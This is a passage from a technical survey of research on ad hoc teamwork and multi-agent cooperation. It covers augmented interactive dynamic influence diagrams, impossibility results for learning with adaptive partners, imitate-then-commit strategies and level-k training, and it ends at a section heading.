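As in the original I-DID, the program also merges models that lead to the same policy, even if one of them learned it and another planned it. *Exploiting Model Equivalences for Solving Interactive Dynamic Influence Diagrams* (Zeng and Doshi, 2014) proved that merging does not change i's solution, as long as the remaining model receives the total probability of the models it replaces. In the paper's tiger game example, a partner that gives a 1% probability to the tiger being on the left follows the same policy as one that gives it 5%, so agent i can treat them as a single model. Dropping models outside the top K, by contrast,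 can remove behaviours that the real partner may show.

The program then solves the diagram from the bottom up as before, using the surviving policies to predict what j will do.

### When the belief crosses the threshold

Agent i does not assume that j will follow the best of the learned policies. It weighs the predictions of all the models that it considers:

P(up) = Σ b(m) P(up | m)

Here b(m) is the probability that i assigns to model m, and P(up | m) is the probability that j goes up if m is correct. The threshold for going right is still one quarter if i values the team total, and one half if it counts only its own half of the meeting reward. Adding a learned policy that goes up raises P(up) above zero, but not necessarily above the threshold.

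The one-move grid shows how much depends on the weights. Suppose that i simulates one learner for each of its own five moves. One of them learns to go up and four learn to go down. Agent i could then weight the results in several ways:

| How i weights the learned policies | P(up) | i's choice if it values the team total | i's choice if it counts only its half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally for each simulated learner | 0.20 | Left | Left |
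| In proportion to the reward each learner earns | 0.34 | Right | Left |
| Equally for each different policy | 0.50 | Right | Indifferent |
| Only the policy with the highest reward | 1.00 | Right | Right |

With equal weights for all five learners, i still goes left. Merging the four that go down doesn't change this, because the merged model keeps their combined probability of 0.8. Agent i changes its move only if it gives more weight to the learner that went up, or drops some of the others. Any traditional level-0 models in the model space also predict "down" and would lower the figures in the first two rows. The effect of adding learned policies therefore depends on how they are then selected and weighted. In tests by Chandrasekaran and colleagues, agents did better with weights that rise with expected reward than with equal weights.

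In every row of the table, i chooses the move with the higher expected reward given its beliefs, just as it did without the learned policies. It needs no extra loyalty to the team and no agreement with j. Once the level-1 agents go to the corner, teamwork spreads up the hierarchy through the same reasoning that had spread the flaw.

A level-0 partner that chooses up or down with equal probability would also raise P(up) above one quarter, without any learning. But random choice soon stops working when a plan takes more than one move. A partner that picks among its five actions at random has only a 1 in 125 chance of following a particular three-move route. Learning can find such a route and store it as a single policy, and i can then give that policy a substantial probability.

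Learned policies do not determine which plan to follow when several are equally good. If both matching outcomes paid 2, learners would find both, and i would have no reason to expect one more than the other. For example, two agents that had each discovered both ways of letting an ambulance pass could still block the road.

### Whose reward the learner receives

The update formula uses the team's reward, even though j is the learner. In the one-move grid, this makes no difference if the agents split the meeting reward equally. When the simulated i goes right, j gets 20 for going up and 15 for going down, so learning from its own reward would also lead j to go up.

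Which reward j learns from matters when the split is uneven. If j receives only 12 of the 40, a j that learns from the team's reward still goes up, but one that learns from its own reward goes down for the 15. If the real j cares only about its own reward, the model trained on the team's reward predicts its behaviour wrongly. Agent i then goes to the corner, finds nobody there and gets 10, when it could have had 15 by going left. Training on the team's reward therefore assumes that the real partner also cares about the team's reward, or at least acts as if it did.

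In the prisoner's dilemma, a learner that receives the sum of both payoffs learns to cooperate. Adding this policy to the model space can convince i that its partner will cooperate. But if i maximises only its own payoff, it will still defect, however confident it is that its partner will cooperate.

The repair therefore suits common-interest games and stag hunts in which the real partner has reason to cooperate. Chandrasekaran and colleagues call their agents self-interested because each one plans for itself, but they test these agents on cooperative tasks. Outside such tasks, an agent also has to judge whether there is a team to join. Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas (2026) extend ad hoc teamwork to agents whose goals may or may not overlap, and write that researchers on machine cooperation have largely not explored this judgement.

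## How well does the enlarged model space work, and what does it depend on?

In three small cooperative tasks, learned policies brought an agent much closer to the best possible team result. Chandrasekaran and colleagues compared the ordinary I-DID with the augmented one, and both with an exact solver that finds this best result by planning for the two agents centrally.

In the grid meeting task, the agents make three or four moves on the nine-cell grid and can sense only whether there is a wall to their left or right. In box pushing, each agent can push a small box to the goal, but the reward is highest if both push a large box together. In the broadcast task, two nodes share a channel that carries one message at a time, so messages collide if both nodes send at once.

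| Task | Steps | Ordinary I-DID | Augmented, equal weights | Augmented, reward-based weights | Exact optimum | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid meeting | 3 | 25.70 | 41.88 | 41.93 | 43.86 | 89% |
| Grid meeting | 4 | 21.55 | 37.15 | 53.26 | 58.75 | 85% |
| Box pushing | 3 | 4.75 | 73.45 | 76.51 | 85.18 | 89% |
| Broadcast | 3 | 1.79 | 2.12 | 2.30 | 2.99 | 43% |
| Broadcast | 4 | 2.80 | 3.13 | 3.17 | 3.89 | 34% |
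| Broadcast | 5 | 3.29 | 4.08 | 4.16 | 4.79 | 58% |

The last column shows the share of the gap between the ordinary I-DID and the optimum that the augmented version closes with reward-based weights. The effect is largest in box pushing, where the ordinary I-DID gets only 6% of the optimum. An agent that doesn't expect help with the large box has no reason to start pushing it.

The broadcast task leaves less to gain, because the ordinary I-DID already gets 60% of the three-step optimum. But the augmented version also closes a smaller share of the remaining gap, possibly because the nodes can take turns in several equally good ways and an agent can't tell from learned policies which one its partner will follow.

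The table shows what agent i expects to earn, which is not necessarily what the pair would earn in play. An I-DID calculates expected reward from i's own beliefs about j, so the figure can rise because i has a better plan or because i is more optimistic. In the one-move grid, an agent that goes right expects 32.5 points if it thinks j is 50% likely to go up and 40 if it is certain j will, although its plan is the same. Some of the gain from reward-based weights may come from this kind of optimism.

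There is also evidence that the plans were good. When i was certain of j's true model, the augmented I-DID produced the same team behaviour as the exact solver. Chandrasekaran and colleagues also report that it found the exact solver's policies in the five-step broadcast task, even though i's expected reward was only 4.16 out of 4.79. They attribute the gap to i's uncertainty about which model of j is correct. On a larger, 16-cell grid, the augmented I-DID reached the three-move optimum of 29.6, while the ordinary version got 19.82.

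### Tests with unfamiliar partners

A second experiment measured the rewards agents collected with different partners. Chandrasekaran and colleagues compared the augmented I-DID with OPAT, a planner that Wu, Zilberstein and Chen introduced in *Online planning for ad hoc autonomous agent teams* (2011). OPAT treats each step as a small one-off game and estimates the payoffs by simulating many possible continuations. It assumes its teammates play optimally. The original version also needs access to the full state of the world and everyone's actions, so Chandrasekaran and colleagues adapted it to work from histories of observations.

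The agents met three types of partner. A random partner followed a random sequence of actions, and a predefined partner followed a repetitive pattern, such as taking each of its four actions twice in a row. An optimal partner played rationally and adapted to its teammate. Each trial lasted 20 steps, and the figures are averages over ten trials.

| Task | Partner | OPAT | Augmented I-DID | Difference |
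|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid meeting | Random | 12.25 | 14.20 | Significant |
| Grid meeting | Predefined | 11.70 | 16.85 | Significant |
| Grid meeting | Optimal | 28.35 | 27.96 | Similar results |
| Box pushing | Random | 29.26 | 36.15 | Significant |
| Box pushing | Predefined | 41.10 | 54.43 | Significant |
| Box pushing | Optimal | 52.11 | 59.20 | Significant |
| Broadcast | Random | 9.68 | 12.13 | Significant |
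| Broadcast | Predefined | 12.80 | 13.22 | Not significant (p = 0.068) |
| Broadcast | Optimal | 16.64 | 15.97 | Similar results |

OPAT in effect assigns a probability of 1 to its partner being the best possible one. With such a partner, it does about as well as the augmented I-DID in two of the three tasks. It does worse with a weaker partner because it keeps planning for the best possible one. The augmented I-DID considers many models of its partner and can learn which one fits. In a 30-step broadcast test, its belief narrowed to a few models, with the highest probability on the true one. The augmented I-DID also earned significantly more than OPAT when an optimal partner replaced a predefined one after 15 steps (p = 0.042).

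This experiment can't show how much of the advantage comes from learned policies, because Chandrasekaran and colleagues did not include an ordinary I-DID, which also revises its beliefs about its partner. Success with a random partner is also weak evidence of teamwork, since that partner does nothing to support its teammate. In 2017, Chandrasekaran and colleagues again reported that the method enables the best team behaviour and works for ad hoc teams in several domains and configurations.

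### What the gains depend on

These are old results on tiny problems. The tasks in the first table have at most 81 states and last at most five steps. How well the method works on other tasks depends on several conditions that these tasks happened to meet.

The weights on the learned policies matter a lot in the four-move grid. With equal weights, the augmented I-DID closes 42% of the gap, about half as much as with reward-based weights. The number of policies the program keeps matters much less. Reducing it from 100 to 32 doesn't change the result with reward-based weights, and lowers the result with equal weights only from 37.15 to 35.33.

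Reward-based weights assume that partners with more profitable policies are more common. This is reasonable if someone designed the partner for the same task, but less so if the partner is a stranger. In a long interaction, i can correct its starting weights by watching what happens, but in a single encounter it must rely on those weights.

The method also depends on the search finding good policies. MCESP can stop at a local optimum, but in several of these tasks a comparison with the exact solver showed that MCESP had found the best policies. This check is possible only when a problem is small enough to solve exactly, so in a larger task a poor result could mean either that cooperation was impossible or that the search failed to find it.

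Learning takes most of the running time, and OPAT is much faster. The problem also grows quickly with the length of the plan. Adding a fourth move in the grid increases the number of histories an agent can face from 13 to 40, and the number of possible policies from 1.2 billion to about 9 × 10²⁷. For the longer task, Chandrasekaran and colleagues increased the number of initial models from 100 to 200 and the number of simulated policies for i from 32 to 100. They call MCESP the bottleneck and suggest trying other forms of reinforcement learning.

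All three tasks reward teamwork, so none tests what happens when the partner would rather work alone. The older level-0 models can predict a partner that goes for the 15 points instead of a meeting, but the reward-based weights reduce their influence.

### When the real partner is missing

Agent i can identify its partner only if the model space includes a model of that partner. The agent revises its beliefs by multiplying each model's probability by how well the model predicted the latest observation. A model that starts with zero probability therefore stays at zero, however strong the evidence for it. An agent's beliefs contain a "grain of truth" if they give nonzero probability to what is true.

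Suppose two agents play the one-move grid repeatedly, and j alternates between going up and going down. Agent i considers only two models of j, one that goes up in 90% of rounds and one that goes down in 90%, and starts by treating them as equally likely. When j goes up, i becomes 90% sure of the first model and expects j to go up again with 82% probability. Instead, j goes down, which returns i to even odds before j goes up again.

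Agent i is most confident when it is wrong, and playing more rounds doesn't help. If it values the team total, it goes right every round and the team averages 32.5 points. An agent that knew the pattern would go left every other round, and the team would average 35.

If the models allow no exceptions, the failure is more abrupt. Suppose j always goes up in one model and always goes down in the other. After j has made one move of each kind, i has ruled out both models, and Bayes' rule no longer gives it any belief. *Diversifying Agent's Behaviors in Interactive Decision Models* describes this problem, in which no model can explain the observations, and notes that most I-DID research avoids it by assuming that the model space contains the partner's true behaviour.

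The paper's remedy is to choose a varied set of candidate policies. The program extracts characteristic sequences of actions and observations from the known policies, builds new policies around them, and adds these to the set until its diversity stops rising. One of its two measures of diversity is:

D = Σ (sₜ + fₜ) / |Ω|ᵗ⁻¹, summed from t = 1 to T

Here sₜ is the number of different sequences that are t steps long, fₜ is the number of different policies if one looks only at their first t steps, and |Ω| is the number of possible observations. In the paper's example, four policies with two possible observations contain 2, 5 and 12 different sequences of one, two and three steps, and 2, 3 and 4 different partial policies of those lengths. The diversity is (2 + 2)/1 + (5 + 3)/2 + (12 + 4)/4 = 12. The division gives more weight to differences in early actions, which affect the interaction sooner.

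In one test, agent i played with partners whose policies matched none of its models. The games were the tiger game and a pursuit game in which i's drone tries to catch j's drone before it reaches a safe house. In both, agents with the more diverse set of models, chosen by the measure above, earned more than agents with an ordinary I-DID. However, the experimenters generated these partners from the policies that i already knew. The test shows that diversity helps with unfamiliar variations on known behaviour, but a partner from a different population could be much harder to predict.

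### Evolving and generating partner policies

Another way to fill the model space is to breed new policies from old ones. *Modelling other agents through evolutionary behaviours* (Zeng, Ran and colleagues, 2021) uses a genetic algorithm that treats a policy as a string of actions. The algorithm swaps sections between two policies, occasionally changes a single action, and keeps the policies with the highest expected reward.

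A policy's expected reward depends on what j believes about the world, but a newly bred policy comes without a belief. The program therefore searches for the belief under which the policy does best. If this search is inconclusive, the program tries neighbouring policies. The surviving policies would make sense for a partner with some plausible view of the world.

With evolved policies in its model space, agent i earned more than with the original I-DID in both the tiger game and the pursuit game. In one three-step tiger test, it averaged about −7 points instead of −20. Results in the pursuit game varied widely because i lost heavily whenever it lost track of j. The method was also slower, taking 1,561 seconds instead of 466 to build the model for a four-step pursuit.

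This method may not help with the failure in the grid, because it scores a policy by j's expected reward under a single-agent model. In the one-move grid, the algorithm could find "up" by mutation and then discard it, because "up" earns j less than "down" if j is alone. The augmented I-DID avoids this by training j on the team's reward.

*Variational Auto-encoder Based Solutions to Interactive Dynamic Influence Diagrams* starts from a long record of j's past actions and observations. The program cuts this record into short pieces and assembles them into policy trees, which branch according to what j observes. Many of these trees have gaps because the record doesn't show what j would do after every possible observation. A neural network learns from the incomplete trees and then produces complete ones. During training, mistakes about early actions count more than mistakes about later ones.

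The network can produce many trees, so the program has to choose among them. One version selects a diverse set, while another uses a measure of how clearly the network prefers one action over the others at each point. Agents that used the second version earned more than agents with an ordinary I-DID in both games, and it was the best method overall in the pursuit game. It was also fast on longer problems. The paper gives these times for obtaining ten policy trees:

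| Method | Tiger game, 4 steps | Pursuit game, 4 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary I-DID | 32 s | 407 s |
| Genetic algorithm | 45 s | 637 s |
| Selection for diversity | 574 s | 97 s |
| Neural network | 5 s | 42 s |

In the tests of both the genetic algorithm and the neural network, the experimenters drew the real partner from the candidate models. The results show that more candidates help when one of them is right, but not how often generated policies match a stranger's. The pursuit game is also a contest, in which i uses its predictions to catch j. Better scores there are evidence of better prediction, but prediction alone isn't enough for cooperation. An agent that predicts perfectly that its partner will go for the 15 points still has no reason to go to the corner.

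Research on I-DIDs has continued in this direction. In *Learning Behaviors in Agents Systems with Interactive Dynamic Influence Diagrams*, Conroy and colleagues had already learned models of players from recordings of strategy games, where experts often cannot write such models by hand. *An Evolutionary Framework for Modelling Unknown Behaviours of Other Agents* (2023) evolves several populations of policies instead of one. In *Generative Methods for Solving Interactive Dynamic Influence Diagrams*, Pan, Xiang and colleagues (2026) address the shortage of data about past interactions by combining several generative methods in one framework and adding a new type of autoencoder. They too report better performance than earlier I-DIDs, again on two classic test problems.

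Other researchers have dropped the fixed list of partner types. Gu, Zhao and colleagues use reinforcement learning to train an agent that adapts to arbitrary teammates while seeing only part of the world. However, the agent still has to generalise from the teammates it trained with.

Most of these methods take one agent's point of view and treat the other agent as something to predict. If both agents are revising their beliefs and policies, each is trying to predict behavior that keeps changing. Chandrasekaran, Chen and Doshi (2017) studied this two-sided problem in *On Markov Games Played by Bayesian and Boundedly-Rational Players*. They defined an equilibrium for players with bounded reasoning, established conditions under which one exists, and computed such equilibria in two cooperative tasks.

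## Can any learner be sure of cooperating with a partner that also adapts?

No learner can be sure of cooperating with an adaptive partner unless something limits how that partner adapts. Loftin and Oliehoek (2022) proved this for repeated games in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*. Even if the learner knows its payoffs and the partner forgives every mistake, for any learning algorithm there is a partner with whom it does much worse than some fixed action would have done. Researchers have since looked for realistic limits on the partner that make cooperation learnable.

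### A partner that never forgives

Loftin and Oliehoek start with a simpler case. A learner and its partner play this game over and over, and both receive the number in the cell:

| | Partner plays A | Partner plays B | Partner plays Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Learner plays A** | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| **Learner plays B** | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Suppose there are two possible partners. One plays A as long as the learner plays A, but switches to Safe forever if the learner ever plays B. The other does the same with A and B swapped. Game theorists call such policies grim triggers.

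With either partner, one fixed action earns 2 per round. But the learner must make its first move before seeing anything, and a wrong move limits it to an average of 1 from then on. The best it can do is pick an action by coin toss and stick with it, which earns 3/2 per round in expectation with either partner.

Loftin and Oliehoek concede that grim triggers may seem unrealistic among teammates, but they find it plausible that an agent would retreat to a safe action when its partner doesn't behave as expected.

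### Adaptive regret

To measure what the learner missed, Loftin and Oliehoek define its adaptive regret:

R(π, φ) = max V(e, φ) − V(π, φ), with the maximum taken over all e in E

Here π is the learner's policy, φ is the partner's policy, and V is the learner's long-run average payoff. E is a set of alternative policies, called experts, that the learner could have followed from the start. In the grim-trigger game, the experts are "always A" and "always B", and the learner's regret is 2 − 3/2 = 1/2.

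The more common measure, external regret, compares the learner's payoff with what a fixed action would have earned against the partner's actual moves. It doesn't account for how the partner would have reacted. Suppose two agents play the prisoner's dilemma using tit-for-tat, which means cooperating at first and then copying the other's last move. With the payoffs used earlier, both earn 2 per round. Defecting against that record of cooperation would have earned 3, so each has an external regret of 1 per round. But a tit-for-tat partner would have answered defection with defection, so always defecting would have averaged 1. Neither agent therefore has any adaptive regret.

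Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026) use tit-for-tat in the same way in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*. In their version, players who minimise external regret end up defecting and get 0.2 each, while tit-for-tat players get 0.6.

### Flexible and open-ended partners

A learner has a chance if it can try each expert for a while and trust the result. Loftin and Oliehoek call a partner flexible if this is possible. Formally, every expert e has a true long-run value μₑ, and after any history, the average payoff from following e for s rounds is close to it:

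expected error ≤ c · s⁻ʳ, with r > ¼

The constants c and r do not depend on the history, so a trial of a given length is as reliable after a million rounds as after ten. De Farias and Megiddo's 2003 strategic experts algorithm guarantees no adaptive regret with flexible partners.

But many ordinary learners are not flexible. In fictitious play, one of the oldest learning rules, an agent best-responds to how often its partner has chosen each action so far. Suppose a learner has played A for 1,000 rounds in the game above, and its partner uses fictitious play. If the learner switches to B, the partner keeps playing A for about another 1,000 rounds, because the learner has still played A more often than B. The learner earns nothing in that time, and then 2 per round for as long as it sticks to B. B would look worthless in a trial of 500 rounds. After a million rounds of A, even a trial of 500,000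 rounds would be too short.

Loftin and Oliehoek therefore introduce a weaker condition. A partner is open-ended if each expert has the same long-run value after every possible history:

V(e, φ | h) = μₑ for every history h

An open-ended partner always gives the learner another chance, but there is no limit on how long this may take. Fictitious play meets this condition for fixed actions in common-interest games. If the learner keeps repeating an action, its older moves make up an ever smaller share of the record, so the partner eventually plays the best reply. The rounds lost before then do not affect an average over infinitely many rounds. A grim trigger is not open-ended, because a single wrong move permanently lowers the value of the right action from 2 to 1.

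### The impossibility theorem

Loftin and Oliehoek's main result, Theorem 4.7, concerns games in which each agent has N actions, with N at least 3, and payoffs lie between 0 and 1. For every N there is a game and a set of experts such that, for any learning algorithm, some open-ended partner causes an adaptive regret of at least

½ [ (N − 2)/N − δ ]²

where δ can be as small as one likes. With ten actions, this is about ½ × 0.8² = 0.32, when the best expert could have earned 1. With three actions it is only about 0.06, and it approaches ½ as the number of actions grows.

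The proof uses a coordination game, in which the learner gets 1 if both agents choose the same action and 0 otherwise. The experts are the N fixed actions. If the partner plays at random, the learner averages 1/N whichever action it chooses and learns nothing about which to prefer. Loftin and Oliehoek use such random play to conceal the good actions, in a way that depends on how the learner explores.

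Some learners always eventually settle on one action. When such a learner faces random play, there is a round by which it has almost certainly settled, and at least one action on which it settles no more than 1/N of the time. The partner rewards only that action. It plays at random until the learner has had time to settle, then plays the rewarded action whenever the learner has just played it. Always choosing this action would earn 1 in the long run, but the learner has probably settled on another action and earns 1/N. Its regret is at least (N − 2)/N − δ, or about 0.8 with ten actions.

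Learners that never stop exploring fail against a different partner, one that knows their algorithm. Each time the learner switches to a new action, this partner calculates a time by which the learner will almost certainly have switched again. The partner plays at random until then, and would match the learner's action from then on if the learner kept playing it. Any fixed action would therefore earn 1 in the long run, but the learner keeps switching before the reward begins. With N actions, its regret is at least (N − 1)/N − δ, or about 0.9 for ten actions.

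A learner could also leave it to chance whether it ever settles. A higher chance of settling makes it more vulnerable to the partner designed for learners that settle, but less vulnerable to the one designed for explorers. With ten actions, even the best compromise has a regret of more than 0.35 with one of the two partners. The theorem's 0.32 comes from a simpler formula that gives a slightly lower value.

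Excusing the learner's early mistakes when measuring its regret doesn't help either. Loftin and Oliehoek also define an open-ended regret, which compares the learner only with what an expert could still earn after the worst possible start. The same bound applies, because the partners in the proof are open-ended and an expert can always recover from a bad start.

In the general case, the theorem may need a partner that no computer could run. The partner designed for explorers has to calculate when the learner will switch, and if the learner might settle instead, the calculation may never end. Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether some computable learner could succeed with every computable open-ended partner, but their proof narrows the possibilities. The partner designed for learners that settle only needs to store one round number and one action, so a computer can run it. With ten actions,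 it causes regret for any learner that has more than a 20% chance of settling when it faces random play. A computer can also run the partner for learners that are certain to explore forever. Only learners whose chance of settling is above zero but no more than 20% could avoid regret with both partners.

### Partners with a reason to adapt

The theorem is a worst-case result, and its partners behave strangely for teammates. Even when it shares the learner's payoff, the partner that tracks an explorer plays at random, though it could often earn more by matching the moves it can predict. Loftin and Oliehoek suggest considering only partners that have a reason to adapt.

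One way to restrict the partner is to assume that it is computationally rational, meaning that it uses the simplest program that best-responds to its beliefs about the learner. If the partner is certain that the learner will always play A, it won't use a grim trigger, because always playing A earns as much with a simpler program. If it thinks "always A" and "always B" are equally likely, a policy that adapts is worth the extra complexity. Another way is to assume that the partner is hierarchically rational, meaning that it has a limited level in a cognitive hierarchy whose level-0 agents never adapt. Loftin and Oliehoek did not develop an algorithm for either kind of partner.

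*Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2024) proves guarantees by limiting the partner's memory, using a similar measure of regret for games that move between several states. If the partner can remember everything, total regret can grow in proportion to the number of episodes T, so the learner never improves on average. Limiting memory is not enough by itself, even if the partner's way of responding never changes. The partner's responses to different policies could be completely unrelated, so the learner would have to try every policy, and there are 2¹⁵ = 32,768 of them with just two actions, three states and five steps per episode.

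Nguyen-Tang and Arora therefore also require the partner to respond in the same way to any two of the learner's policies in situations where those policies agree. Total regret then grows only with the square root of the number of episodes, so the average regret over 10,000 episodes is roughly a tenth of the average over 100. They argue that a self-interested partner would behave like this anyway, because arbitrary responses don't improve its payoff. Their algorithms still have to search through the whole list of policies, which is impractical in large games.

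Liu and colleagues study repeated games in which the alternative policies can react to the partner and change over time. They show that average regret can shrink to zero only if there are limits on how much both sides remember and how much the alternative policies change. In their experiments, agents that minimised this kind of regret reached more cooperative outcomes in games such as the stag hunt.

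### Populations with shared conventions

Often a learner only has to join a group whose members already work well together, such as the surgeons in a hospital, so it may not need to cooperate with every possible partner. Loftin, Çelikok and Oliehoek (2023) modelled such groups in *Towards a Unifying Model of Rationality in Multiagent Systems*. Bandyopadhyay, Çelikok and Loftin (2025) extended the model to agents with private preferences in *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate in Populations*.

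In this model, a population is socially intelligent if its members are consistent and compatible. A consistent agent almost certainly ends up with low average external regret, whoever its partner is. Two agents are compatible if they almost certainly do about as well together as in some Nash equilibrium that no other equilibrium Pareto-dominates. This standard is modest because it compares equilibria only with each other. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium of the one-round prisoner's dilemma, so two agents that always defect count as compatible. The model is about finding a good equilibrium and doesn't require agents to escape a social dilemma.

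Bandyopadhyay and colleagues give the example of an experienced and an inexperienced surgeon who operate together repeatedly. Each gets a payoff of 7 if both work cautiously and 6 if both work at a balanced pace. If both work fast, the experienced surgeon gets 4 and the inexperienced one gets 2. At first neither knows how experienced the other is, but they can signal it through the pace they choose over a few operations, which Bandyopadhyay and colleagues call a handshake. After the handshake, the surgeons play the equilibrium their convention prescribes. If one of them gets the handshake wrong, or regret rises too high, the other switches to a safe learning rule that keeps its own regret low.

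Since a handshake can be any sequence of actions, an outsider cannot work it out by reasoning. In 2023, Loftin and colleagues left open whether a single agent could still learn to cooperate with any socially intelligent partner. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues proved that it cannot without further information about the population. They therefore give the outsider, an AI agent, records of K games between members of the population. They judge the agent by its altruistic regret, which is how far its partner's payoff falls short of what the partner would get in the efficient equilibrium least favourable to that partner. The AI agent is an assistant and need not be self-interested, although its partners are.

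Even with records, a partner's consistency alone is not enough for the AI to be sure of cooperating. Suppose the AI chooses between two actions, one of which gives its partner 4 and the other 2, and the partner's type determines which action gives 4. If the partner's own actions don't affect its payoff, it has no external regret whatever it does, and its behaviour need not reveal its type. Even with unlimited records, the AI could only guess, and would be wrong half the time.

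If partners are compatible but not consistent, a single mistake can ruin the rest of the game, because nothing restricts how they respond to it. In the worst case, members exchange random codes and each must answer the other's code correctly in round k. The AI's expected altruistic regret over a game of T rounds is then at least

(T − k)/e × (N − 2)/(N − 1) × min{ ½, ((N − 1)ᵏ⁻¹ − 1)/(2K + 1) }

With four actions, a ten-round handshake and 10,000 recorded games, the partner loses at least 12% of the maximum payoff in the remaining rounds. A million records reduce this lower bound to about 0.2%, but each extra handshake round triples the number of records needed for the same bound. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues prove a bound with the same exponential growth for populations that are both consistent and compatible. With no records, the loss is a fixed share of the rest of the game.

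### Imitate, then commit

Fortunately, an outsider does not have to imitate the population for the whole game. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues propose a strategy called imitate-then-commit, which uses compatibility to find a good joint plan and consistency to keep the partner on it:

1. For the first m rounds, the AI copies what members did after the same history in the records. If it has no record of that history, it acts at random.
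2. It then counts how often each pair of actions occurred in those m rounds.
3. It draws one of the partner's actions at random, in proportion to how often the partner played it.
4. For the rest of the game, it mixes its own actions in the proportions in which they occurred together with that partner action.

Suppose both agents in the matching game played A in 80% of the imitation rounds and B in the other 20%. The AI then commits to A with 80% probability and to B with 20%. The partner's best reply is to match, which earns it an expected 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.8 per round, the same as its earlier average. In general, the partner can get its earlier average by repeating the drawn action, so its best reply is worth at least as much. A consistent partner will find a reply nearly as good as the best. In their 2024 preprint, Loftin and colleagues call the AI's committed play "coercive" because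 it makes cooperation the partner's best option.

The resulting guarantee limits the average altruistic regret per round:

regret ≤ δ(K) + ε₁ + δ₁ + (T − m)/T × (ε₀ + δ₀)

δ(K) = min{ 1, N²⁽ᵐ⁺¹⁾ m log(K)/K }

The terms ε₀ and δ₀ measure how far the population is from perfect consistency, and ε₁ and δ₁ measure how far it is from perfect compatibility over the first m rounds. The term δ(K) is the loss from imperfect imitation, which depends on m rather than the full length of the game. With three actions, three rounds of imitation and ten million records, δ(K) is about 0.03. If the AI had to imitate for 100 rounds, the factor N²⁽ᵐ⁺¹⁾ alone would have 97 digits.

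The imitation phase cannot be very short, though, because the agents must be doing well on average by the time it ends. Suppose a one-round handshake earns nothing and each round of the equilibrium afterwards earns 1. The average shortfall then takes ten rounds to fall to 0.1, and with three actions the factor is about 31 billion. The AI may need fewer records than this guarantee requires, but the guarantee is practical only for very short handshakes and few actions.

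In *Social Cooperation in Conversational AI Agents*, Çelikok, Bandyopadhyay and Loftin (2025) apply the model to assistants based on language models. They imagine a team lead who spends weeks teaching an assistant to be tactful and to assign work fairly, but it keeps making the same mistakes. Her colleagues stop telling it about their personal constraints, the assistant doesn't ask, and she eventually gives up on it. Records of people working with each other may not contain such reactions to a machine, so an assistant trained to copy people may not learn how to recover. Çelikok and colleagues conclude that imitation, including supervised fine-tuning on human conversations, may be the wrong training objective for long relationships. They base this on the imitate-then-commit guarantee, which treats a working relationship as a repeated game with a fixed list of actions. They did not test the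 idea on a language model.

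## Does training agents level by level make better partners?

When everyone wants the same result, agents trained level by level cooperate better with unfamiliar partners that adapt than agents trained together or only with fixed partners. *NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) showed this by turning the level-k hierarchy into a training schedule, following Loftin and Oliehoek's suggestion to limit how deeply the partner reasons. Training in levels also addresses two older problems: agents that learn together develop habits that outsiders misread, and agents that learn with fixed partners never discover that a partner may respond to them.

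### Private conventions

A simple way to train a team is self-play, in which an agent practises with copies of itself. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, illustrate a problem with this method using a game with ten levers. Two players each choose a lever without communicating, and they score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the other is worth 0.9. Self-play agents settle on one of the nine and score 1 with their training partner. But an agent from another training run has probably settled on a different lever, so agents from separate runs score only 1/9 on average when paired. They would do better to choose the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one that differs from the others.

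Other-play is a training method that finds this lever. It maximises the following quantity:

average over all φ of J(π₁, φ(π₂))

J is the team's expected reward, π₁ and π₂ are the two policies, and φ is a relabelling that leaves the game unchanged, such as swapping two levers that both give a reward of 1. Because the labels change at random, agents can't agree on one of the nine identical levers.

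The same problem occurs in Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Players see everyone's cards except their own and rely on hints. Self-play agents averaged 23.97 with their training partners and 2.52 with agents from other runs. One agent used a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", while its partner understood it as "play your second card". Shuffling the colours during training, a method called other-play, raised the average with agents from other runs to 15.32. Adding an exercise in judging which cards were playable raised it to 22.07. Twenty members of a board game club averaged 15.75 with an other-play agent and 9.15 with a self-play agent. The method only works if the designer knows which relabellings leave the game unchanged.

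Hu and colleagues also tried k-level training in Hanabi, without success. Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, made it work by training all levels at the same time. They started from a level-0 player that moves at random and so can't send hidden signals. When they finished training each level before starting the next, a level-5 agent scored 22.77 with the level-4 agent it had trained with, but 17.04 with level-4 agents from other runs. When they trained the levels together, the scores were 23.47 and 23.16. An agent has less opportunity to rely on its partner's quirks if the partner keeps changing.

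### Varied but fixed partners

Another approach is to train one agent with many partners. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse and colleagues, 2021) introduced fictitious co-play, in which an agent trains with a population of self-play agents and their earlier, less skilled versions. Strouse and colleagues tested the method in a simulator based on the cooking game Overcooked. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) had introduced the simulator as a test of cooperation with people. The resulting agents scored higher with unfamiliar agents and people than both self-play agents and agents trained with a model of human play.

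But training with varied partners doesn't guarantee that an agent learns to adapt. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) explains that training with a whole population of partners often produces a single static policy for all of them. To adapt, an agent needs several strategies and enough memory to tell partners apart, and training can stop at the static policy before the agent develops these. Learning to adapt becomes harder as the population gets larger and more varied. The paper proposes grouping partners by behaviour, training a specialist for each group, and choosing a specialist after watching the new partner.

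Even an agent that adapts successfully to fixed partners learns only to follow. A fixed partner won't change its plan, so the agent gains nothing by trying to lead it. If two such agents meet, each may wait for the other to begin.

Some learners fail to adapt even to fixed partners. In *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, Jing, Li and colleagues (2026) tested sequence models designed to improve from the record of earlier play, without further training. The models played a version of Overcooked in which each cook sees only part of the kitchen. With unfamiliar teammates whose policies never changed, the models often scored below random baselines and barely improved as play continued.

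### How nested training works

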